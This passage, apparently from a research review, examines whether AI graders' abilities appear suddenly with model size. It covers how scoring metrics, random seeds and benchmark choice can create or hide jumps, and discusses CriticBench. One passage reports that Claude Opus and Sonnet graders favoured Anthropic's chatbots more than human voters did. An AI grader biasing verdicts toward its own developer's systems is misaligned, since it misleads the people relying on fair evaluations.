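Their example uses two models that ignore the question. Each MMLU question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. The first model always gives option A a probability of 1. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so this model scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not, an average of 1.5. The second model gives every option 0.25 and always scores 0.75. Its score is half the first model's average, but neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On this test, only a score below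 0.75 is evidence of skill.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 2023 result in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the tasks shown. They assume that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low. If they are right, the smooth curves could show small models becoming less overconfident before any of them could do the task.

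They make a similar objection to using only the probability of the correct option. An earlier study found that this measure improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But wrong options also became more probable, as with LaMDA, and the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only late in training.

This evidence is limited. The researchers applied continuous metrics to only two of the four datasets on which improvement started late, both multiple-choice, so exact match may still explain the flat part of the GSM8K curves. Performance also rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the finding is a turning point rather than a sudden jump. Even so, anyone who extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would have predicted no improvement.

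### Identical training set-ups with different outcomes

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameter values and, usually, the order of its data. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so they cannot show how much the result depends on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

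At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. When the researchers followed single seeds across sizes, some curves jumped and others rose steadily. A curve jumps when models of neighboring sizes come from different groups. The typical score within a group changes only gradually with size, so a curve looks smooth if all its models come from the same group.

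Suppose that a grader choosing between two answers either learns to compare them, and is then right 90% of the time, or does not, and is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that the share of runs that learn it rises steadily with size:

| Parameters | Runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 billion | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 70% | 50% or 90% |
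| 8 billion | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 16 billion | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Average accuracy rises by eight points with each doubling, although no single model scores 70%. A researcher who trains one model per size has about a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from 50% to 90%, which could come at any of the four steps. The researcher has a 41% chance of seeing at least one model fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which would look like a loss of ability with size. In the remaining 2% of cases, the curve is flat.

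In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where a group of successful runs appeared abruptly. The researchers take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task, which is well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A jump in a single series of models can therefore overstate how large a model has to be to do the task.

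The runs also formed two groups when the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, a metric with no cut-off, so exact match did not produce the split.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. All runs of the larger model were around or above 25%. The smaller model's loss on MMLU also split into groups, but its ordinary training loss did not.

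The split in Qwen mostly reflected whether runs answered in a valid format. Runs near 0% failed to give a valid option, and the better group included runs that scored little better than chance. The experiment also reset two layers rather than pretraining the model again, so it doesn't show how much fully independent runs of a large model would differ.

In a third experiment, larger models became more consistent but not always correct. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or move the first one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". On such sentences, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned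 the wrong rule. A larger grader could similarly learn to apply a rule such as "prefer the more detailed answer" consistently, if its training examples did not rule it out.

### Attention patterns behind sudden gains

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token draws on each earlier token. They used models from Pythia, an open family with checkpoints from throughout training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

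One task was to copy a string. The prompt contained the string, then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also learned to copy earlier in training, on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The answer is a single token and its probability is a continuous measure, so neither answer length nor a cut-off can explain the jump.

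The researchers then tested whether attention was responsible:

1. They took the last checkpoint before the leap and the first one after it, and gave both the same prompt.
2. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced the attention pattern of one head with the pattern from the later checkpoint and recorded how much the probability of the correct token changed.
3. After doing this for every head, they replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential heads at once.

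This recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, and the earlier model could now do the task with its parameters unchanged. Copying needed at least two heads, one that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy. The same approach worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

Choosing heads by their effect on a prompt and then measuring their combined effect on the same prompt favors a large result. But in the 410-million-parameter model, the influential heads for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, which suggests that they have a general role in copying. The study covers only elementary tasks and models below 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether grading develops the same way.

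The leap also came at different times for different examples of the same task, so accuracy averaged over many examples would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them. The curve on a grading benchmark could therefore be smooth even if graders improved suddenly on particular kinds of answer, such as those with a sign error.

Warning signs may still precede sudden gains. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and studied their ability to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. This ability has a known precursor, an attention head that attends to the previous token. When this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of about 15% of training. In an artificial language that made the precursor useful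 for other reasons, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the ability. Adding a second signal, based on the model's behavior, removed the false alarms. The study covers one ability in very small models, and Howe notes that most abilities have no known precursor.

### Forecasts of averages and of single tasks

Other research shows that performance can be very predictable, at least on average. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the average error rate over 17 tasks followed a simple function of the loss L on held-out text:

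error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The experiments behind the forecast took a twentieth of the computation needed to train that model. They repeated this for three collections of training text, and these were the relative errors of the forecasts:

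| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | School science (ARC-Easy) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 26% |
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 80% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 82% |

If the true error rate is 30%, a forecast with a relative error of 3% would be about 29% or 31%, while one with a relative error of 80% could be 54%. Forecast errors on single tasks presumably cancel out in the average. Grading is closer to a single task than to an average of 17, so the two right-hand columns are the better guide to how well anyone could forecast grading performance.

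The choice of tasks also helped the forecast. Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by ten points. That rule tends to leave out tasks that stay flat in small models and rise later. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate the results. However, removing the largest input, the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raised the forecast's error for RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.64%.

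Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and sorted them by the shape of their curves. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly, as the formula describes. On the others, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly. These models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard for them, and the 39% figure may not hold for larger models.

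The experimental set-up also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of a second project that used several of the same tasks and training corpora. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the curve changed direction in one project and was smooth in the other. The projects had used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of losses. A grading study that tests three models of similar size could miss a real improvement for the same reason.

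Poor tuning can also make small models look erratic. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) trained models with 4 million or more parameters, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no regular relation between scale and loss, but with 256 they could fit an accurate one. The larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. If a developer tunes a whole family lightly, its smallest models may therefore fall further short of their best performance than its largest, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

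Forecasts can also work when they predict the best available result rather than a particular model's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. Limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. The limit in mathematics kept rising. A developer might use such an estimate to judge how good a grader of a given size could be, but their own grader may fall well short of it.

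### Curves that fall before they rise

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected such tasks. Zhao and colleagues recount that when researchers tested even larger models, performance on most of the winning tasks recovered after its initial fall, forming a U-shaped curve.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) connects these curves to sudden gains. The study sorted questions by difficulty in six datasets with reported jumps. On hard questions, performance fell with scale before it rose. On easy ones, it rose, fell and then rose again. The average score stays flat while these trends cancel out and jumps once both are rising. The opposing trends also appeared under a version of the Brier score.

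A dip can have a different cause when results depend on the random seed. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to count, then tested them on sequences longer than those used in training. Average accuracy fell and then rose as width increased, because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Among the successful runs, accuracy improved with each increase in width.

### What one grader per size can show

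A study that tests one grader per size usually reports a margin of error based on the number of test items. For 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin is about three points either way. This margin covers only the choice of pairs and leaves out the difference another seed would have made, which was as much as 40 points in the invented example above.

The direct remedy is to repeat the training. If 30% of runs at some size succeed, a single run will fail 70% of the time, five runs will all fail 17% of the time, and ten runs will all fail 3% of the time. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model ten times, and most developers release only one model per size. Preference models are a partial exception because researchers can repeat the last stage of training with new seeds and compare the loss curves as well as the accuracies.

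Prompted graders can be checked with less compute by testing checkpoints. If models of several sizes fall on one curve when grading accuracy is plotted against pretraining loss, as they did for Du and colleagues, a gain with size is less likely to be an accident of one run. Testing several families also helps, although families can differ for reasons unrelated to scale. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that one of their five families, INCITE, deviated slightly from the rest, and they suspected that its training text had included benchmark questions.

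Seeds matter less to a developer choosing among existing graders, because the developer will use the same models that were tested. They matter more for predicting how a model of an untested size will perform. Suppose one model is tested at each of three sizes, and accuracy is 52% at 2 billion parameters, 55% at 7 billion and 81% at 30 billion. The third grader is clearly the best of the three, but these results don't show that grading requires 30 billion parameters, or that another 30-billion-parameter model trained in the same way would also reach 81%.

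## How the scoring of graders can create or hide a jump

The objection that a metric can create a jump also applies to tests of graders. Some scores make a steady improvement in grading look like a jump, and others hide large differences in quality between graders.

### Credit only for a complete rubric

Teachers often mark with a rubric, a list of points that an answer should satisfy. As an illustration, suppose that a rubric has eight items and a grader decides for each one whether a pupil's answer satisfies it. A researcher could report the share of items that the grader gets right, or the share of answers on which it gets all eight right. If errors are independent, the second figure is the first raised to the eighth power, the same p^L effect that delays the climb of exact match on long answers:

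| Accuracy per item | All eight items right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |

The first ten-point gain in item accuracy adds about 4 points to the strict score, and the gain from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 26. Someone who saw only the strict score might conclude that the ability to apply a rubric emerges at a particular model size.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a grader that misreads an answer will probably get several items wrong at once. If errors always occurred together, the strict score would equal the item accuracy and the curve would not bend. The strict score of a grader with an item accuracy of 0.80 could therefore be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.80, depending on how much its errors cluster.

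Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, used a strict score of this kind. They generated pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw in one turn of one conversation. A grader got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw it was. When they dropped the type of flaw from the requirement, the gaps between the 21 graders shrank, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.968).

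The 21 graders included three Qwen3.5 models, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Their Elo ratings were 1373, 1422 and 1571, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. Each rating has a margin of error of about 40 points, so the 149-point gain between the two larger models is clear, but the 49-point gain between the two smaller ones could be noise.

### The same correct verdict in both orders

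Many studies show a grader each pair of answers in both orders to guard against position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Some give credit only if the grader picks the better answer both times. A grader that always picks the first answer scores 50% if each pair is shown once in random order, but 0% if it has to be correct in both orders.

More generally, suppose a grader recognizes the better answer in a share k of the pairs and picks the first answer in the rest. If the answers are in random order, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k) / 2. Its score under the stricter rule is k, which equals 2a − 1. This score is a linear function of accuracy, so the rule doubles each gain but adds no jump.

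A jump can still arise if models of different sizes guess in different ways. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Behavior | Accuracy, random order | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Guesses at random each time | 50% | 25% |
| Medium | Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Large | Recognizes the better answer in 80% of pairs, otherwise picks the first | 90% | 80% |

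The medium model is no worse than the small one at telling good answers from bad ones, even though scores under the stricter rule drop sharply before they jump. The small model's 25% is due to luck.

Other studies record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the grader that always picks the first answer scores 50% again. Curves from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

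### Rounded marks, average marks and the marking scale

A prompted grader that gives marks from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each possible mark. Software often keeps only the most probable one. A continuous alternative is the average of the marks, weighted by their probabilities:

average mark = Σ m × p(m)

where p(m) is the probability of mark m. Suppose that a teacher gave an essay a 4, and that three sizes of one model hesitate between 3 and 4 (the figures are invented):

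| Model | p(3) | p(4) | Most probable mark | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.30 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3 | 3.45 |
| Large | 0.45 | 0.55 | 4 | 3.55 |

The average moves toward the teacher's mark at both steps, but the rounded mark stays at 3 after the first and switches to 4 after the second, even though the second step is smaller. As with two-way verdicts, agreement over a whole class of essays will jump only if many of their averages cross the midpoint at the same model size. Rounding also creates ties. Essays with averages of 2.6 and 3.4 could both receive a 3, and their marks would no longer show which had the higher average.

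Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, compared several ways of getting a score from the same model. They used ten language models and eight preference models to score the answers of 63 chatbots to 500 instructions. Each language model worked in four set-ups:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was good, scored by the probability of "yes" relative to "no"
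- a comparison with an answer from an older version of GPT-4

Even with a range of 0 to 100, the models kept returning the same few numbers, which produced many ties. The yes-or-no probabilities were continuous, but most were very close to 0 or 1.

The researchers then ranked the chatbots by these scores and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Numbers averaged 0.75, labels 0.74, comparisons 0.71 and probabilities 0.68. So a continuous score can remove the effect of rounding and still be a worse guide to quality. The choice of set-up mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, and the best set-up differed between models. A study that uses one prompt for every model size may therefore favor some sizes.

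The range of marks also affects measured agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six language models to mark 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike the Pearson correlation, falls if one side consistently gives higher marks. Agreement between the average student mark and the average model mark was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Because both groups could give fractions on every scale, these differences come from the range of numbers rather than rounding.

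The best scale was not the same for every grader:

| Grader | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |
| Difference | 0.220 | 0.168 | 0.167 |

GPT-4o's lead over Mistral 7B was about a third larger on the 0–5 scale than on the other two scales. Mistral 7B's marks on MT-Bench answers were also less consistent across the three scales, with an agreement of 0.48, compared with 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Size is not the only influence on consistency, since DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger than either model, reached 0.68.

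### Percent agreement and correction for chance

Cohen's kappa might look like another possible source of jumps, because it subtracts chance agreement and rescales the result. On a test with two equally common labels, it cannot be one. Chance agreement is then 0.5 whatever mix of verdicts the grader gives, so for a grader with accuracy a,

κ = (a − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2a − 1

Accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become kappas of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If kappa jumps on such a test, accuracy has jumped too.

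When one label is much more common than the others, percent agreement can hide a real gain. For example, the two graders both had 90% agreement, but their kappas were 0 and 0.44.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found this with models that have long since been overtaken. Their graders had to mark short answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers in the prompt. The researchers compared percent agreement with Scott's pi, which is calculated like kappa except that chance agreement comes from the average of the two sides' label shares:

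E = Σ [(g + h) / 2]²

where g and h are the shares of items to which the grader and the human give a label.

Individual people agreed with the majority of three people 98.5% of the time, for a pi of 0.962. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.61, so each additional percentage point of agreement raises pi by about 0.026. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters had well over 80% agreement but a pi of only 0.59, while the 70-billion-parameter version had a pi of about 0.88. At the same ratio, that gap of 0.29 in pi corresponds to only about 11 percentage points of agreement.

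Graders with more than 90% agreement could misstate a chatbot's overall test score by more than 10 points, while those with a pi above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points.

Chance correction can also fail completely if the better answer is always in the same position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks, including RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair. A grader's chance agreement then equals its actual agreement, so kappa is 0 for good and bad graders alike. Percent agreement errs in the opposite direction, because a grader that always picks the first answer would score 100%. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

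### Gains that appear on one benchmark and not on another

The other two benchmarks in that study were MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labeled by human preference, and JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labeled by objective correctness. On MT-Bench, the kappas of all 21 graders fell between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Some examples show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

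| Grader | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.782 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |

Across the three OpenAI models, kappa almost doubled on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench. The models are successive releases rather than different sizes of one model, but the results show that a large improvement in judging correctness can go undetected on a preference benchmark.

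Disagreement between people is a likely reason. On MT-Bench, people agree with each other 63% of the time when ties are counted, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. GPT-4o had already reached that level. Once a grader matches people about as well as they match each other, further gains in skill can raise its kappa only slightly.

The last two rows complicate this account. Llama 3.3 has nearly nine times as many parameters as Qwen 3 8B and scored clearly higher on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but the two scored about the same on JudgeBench. The benchmark that best separates most graders can therefore fail to separate a particular pair. The models also come from different families, so size may not explain the differences.

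Norman and colleagues also emphasize that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. Most of this gap is probably due to how they treated ties. They left out comparisons that people called a tie when they calculated percent agreement, but apparently included them when they calculated kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.489, nearly the same as GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties and kappa of about 0.49 with ties in 2023. A study could therefore find a large difference between two equally good graders if it compared one's percent agreement without ties to the other's kappa with ties.

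### Ranking systems instead of grading items

Developers often need to know which of two chatbots is better overall and don't need every single verdict to be right. This changes how accuracy translates into usefulness. As an illustration, suppose that two chatbots answer 1,000 questions and the better one gives the better answer to 60% of them. If a grader has accuracy a on each comparison and errs equally often in either direction, the better chatbot's expected share of wins is

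0.6 × a + 0.4 × (1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2 × a

Chance moves the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), which gives these results:

| Accuracy per comparison | Expected wins for the better chatbot | Probability of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 51% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 99% |

A grader that is wrong in 40% of individual comparisons still ranks the better chatbot higher nine times out of ten. If researchers scored graders only by their rankings, they would see scores rise steeply when accuracy is just above chance and then barely change, even if accuracy kept rising from 0.70 to 0.95.

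The calculation holds only if the grader's errors favor neither chatbot. A grader could be right in 80% of comparisons and make all of its errors in favor of the weaker chatbot. The better one would then win only 40% of comparisons, and the grader would almost always rank the two incorrectly. Gera and colleagues distinguish between how well a grader judges single items and how well it ranks systems, and they found many biases toward particular systems. For example, the chatbot GPT-4-0613 came 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank across the graders' rankings was 38th. Graders whose biases varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

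Model size made little difference to the rankings. With the best set-up for each size, Llama 3.1 reached a Kendall's tau of 0.78 at 8 billion parameters, 0.80 at 70 billion and 0.81 at 405 billion. The smallest model put about 89% of chatbot pairs in the same order as people did, and the largest, about 50 times its size, did so for about 90%. Several preference models with 8 billion parameters did as well as the largest language models. The larger Llama models may still have been better at single comparisons, because ranking performance can level off while accuracy on single comparisons keeps improving.

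In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, a simple program that checked whether an answer contained the reference text agreed with human graders with a Scott's pi of only 0.64, yet its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66 and a ranking correlation of 0.98. Both ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which was far better at grading single answers.

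More recent results are less reassuring. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, each with one human vote. They also tested how many verdicts a grader needed before it reliably picked the chatbot that people preferred, for 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference:

| Grader | Kappa on single comparisons | Kendall's tau for the ranking | Pairs unresolved with up to 100 verdicts |
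|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

The first two graders behaved much as the calculation predicts. They often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the chatbots well, and they usually needed only 25 verdicts per pair. The unresolved pairs for the other graders suggest that their errors lean in one direction, and collecting more verdicts does not correct such errors. Opus and Sonnet, for example, favored Anthropic's chatbots more than the voters did. The two cheaper models at the top were closer to the voters' preferences, but as Han and Kim point out, this does not make their verdicts more correct.

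Systems are also harder to rank when they are close in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of search systems, notes that a high correlation between rankings does not show whether a grader can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. In the illustration above, if the better chatbot truly wins only 52% of comparisons, a grader with 70% accuracy ranks the two correctly about 69% of the time, and even a perfect grader does so only about 90% of the time. A larger grader could therefore be worth its cost for comparing two similar chatbots but make no difference for ranking chatbots that differ widely in quality.

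### Tests with too few items

On a two-way choice with balanced labels, a grader that guesses will score above 50% about half the time. To rule out luck at the usual 95% level, its score on n items has to exceed roughly

0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 200 items, this cut-off is about 57%. With 2,000 items, it is about 52%. The following table gives the probability that graders of different true accuracy will pass:

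| True accuracy | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5% | 14% |
| 53% | 13% | 77% |
| 55% | 29% | 99% |
| 60% | 81% | over 99% |
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

If these were five sizes of one model, a researcher with 200 items would probably report that the three smallest could not grade and that the ability appeared at the fourth. With 2,000 items, the same researcher would probably detect the ability at the second size.

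The remedy is to report each grader's accuracy with its margin of error instead of sorting graders by whether they beat chance. On 200 items, a score of 55% has a margin of about seven points either way, so the grader could be guessing or could have a true accuracy of 60%.

### Unreadable replies and default verdicts

Before software can score a grader, it has to find a verdict in the reply. Some replies contain none, because the model ignored the requested format, refused or ran out of space. Researchers then have to decide how to count the missing verdict. Suppose that three sizes of a model are equally good graders, with 70% accuracy whenever they give a readable verdict, and differ only in how often they give one (again with invented figures):

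| Model | Readable replies | Score if the rest count as wrong | Score if the rest are left out | Score if a coin toss replaces the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 28% | 70% | 58% |
| Medium | 70% | 49% | 70% | 64% |
| Large | 98% | 69% | 70% | 70% |

If unreadable replies count as wrong, a small model can seem far worse than guessing, and a large one can seem to have learned to grade when only its formatting has improved. Leaving out unreadable replies avoids this, but it can inflate a small model's score if its replies tend to be unreadable on the hardest items. A score is easier to interpret if the researcher also reports the share of readable replies.

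Recent commercial models rarely give unreadable replies. In Han and Kim's study, no grader gave more than four out of 10,000. Refusals were more common, with 76 from Opus and 39 from Sonnet, and Han and Kim treated both refusals and unreadable replies as missing. Small open models may be less dependable, since the smaller of the retrained Qwen2.5 models gave invalid answers. Models that reason at length before answering can also use up the permitted output before reaching a verdict. Partly for this reason, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited such reasoning where they could, so their results may understate what these models can do when allowed to reason.

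A reply can also be readable but uninformative about the work if the grader gives the same verdict whenever it is unsure. In Tang and colleagues' test, the weakest graders named "evasion" as the flaw too often, by up to 41.6 percentage points, while the strongest showed almost no such bias. Evasion was the true flaw in about 17% of the pairs, so a grader that always named it could score no higher than that under the strict rule, however well it recognized the better conversation. A larger model that stopped doing this could improve abruptly on the strict score even if it was no better at choosing between conversations.

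A default verdict can also hide an ability that another set-up would reveal. When Gera and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to compare answers with those of the older GPT-4, it rated most of them about equal. Its tau of 0.78, close to that of the 405-billion-parameter version, came from the yes-or-no question, for which the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of its stated verdicts.

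## Judging whether an answer is correct, by model size

Some grading tasks have a definite right and wrong, such as checking a sum, a program or a factual answer. These tasks give the cleanest test of whether larger graders are better, because the reference labels don't depend on taste. The most explicit claim that grading is an emergent ability also comes from such tasks.

### A claim of emergence from 2023

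Eric Jang, an AI researcher, suggested in March 2023 that the ability to criticize answers might appear only above a certain model size. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark they called CriticBench. They built it in four steps:

1. Google's PaLM-2 models answered questions from GSM8K (mathematics word problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model answered each question 64 or 100 times, which gave 780,000 usable answers.
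2. Software labeled every answer as right or wrong, using reference answers or, for programs, automatic tests.
3. For each question and model, the researchers drew one right answer and one convincing wrong one. In mathematics and TruthfulQA, the wrong one had to give the model's most frequent wrong answer. In programming, it had to pass as many tests as possible but fail at least one.
4. They kept questions on which the model was torn, meaning that it gave the right answer about as often as its favorite wrong one. For mathematics, the ratio of the two had to lie between 0.35 and 1.41. For programming, they removed only the easier questions.

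The resulting test had 3,234 items, half of them with correct answers, so guessing scores 50%. One item asks for the price of each razor when someone buys two packs of four at $4 a pack, with one pack free and a $2 coupon. The answer to be graded, 75 cents, is wrong because it charges for both packs. The correct price is 25 cents. The grader received a few worked examples, then wrote an analysis of each answer before judging it right or wrong.

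Every pretrained model of medium size or smaller, including those from Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families, scored close to 50% on mathematics and TruthfulQA. Only PaLM-2-L, the largest, did clearly better, and even it scored just 54.14% on programming. Luo and colleagues concluded that the results supported Jang's hypothesis.

The researchers separately tested self-critique, in which a model grades its own answers. Larger PaLM-2 models were better at it on mathematics, but on TruthfulQA, models of all sizes did about as well as guessing. The researchers suggest that wrong answers in mathematics usually come from slips in reasoning or calculation, which a second look can catch, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA usually come from false information the model has learned, which also affects its grading.

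### Why the threshold may come from the test

The metric in CriticBench is two-way accuracy on balanced items, so the length of the answer cannot produce a jump in the way that exact match does. The length of the grader's reasoning might, through the same p^L effect. Suppose that a grader needs five correct steps to reach a sound verdict and otherwise guesses. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × p⁵:

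| Accuracy per step | Accuracy of the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 54% |
| 0.70 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 80% |

The choice of questions matters even more. Suppose a grader solves the problem once and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. On a torn question, a model might give the right answer 40% of the time, its most common wrong answer 40% of the time and something else in the remaining 20%. As a grader of those two answers, it would accept the right one 40% of the time and reject the wrong one 60% of the time, for an accuracy of 50%. A larger model that gives the right answer 70% of the time and that wrong answer 10% of the time would score 80%. Selecting torn questions therefore pushes a grader's accuracy toward chance when the grader is about as capable as the models that wrote the answers. On items they had not selected this way, Luo and colleagues found that graders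 were more accurate on questions where the model was more certain. A test with easier questions might have put the threshold at a smaller model size.

The evidence about size is also thin. The claim depends on one model being above chance, and Google did not publish parameter counts for PaLM-2, so outsiders cannot tell how much larger the large model was than the medium one. Only ChatGPT, which the researchers included for reference, had instruction tuning. The results could therefore reflect the size at which an untuned model can follow a grading prompt. The researchers counted replies with no verdict as "correct", which gives 50% on balanced items, the same as guessing, although they report that such replies were rare.

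A continuous measure such as the AUROC could settle whether small models had no ability at all. The AUROC is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a grader that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose half the answers are right, and a grader gives every right answer an 80% chance of being correct and every wrong answer a 70% chance. It accepts them all, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1. The AUROC would support emergence only if it stayed at 0.5 across several smaller sizes and then rose. Luo and colleagues did not report such a measure. The earlier work on P(True), in which the probability was available, found mostly gradual improvement.

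### The gap between solving and checking

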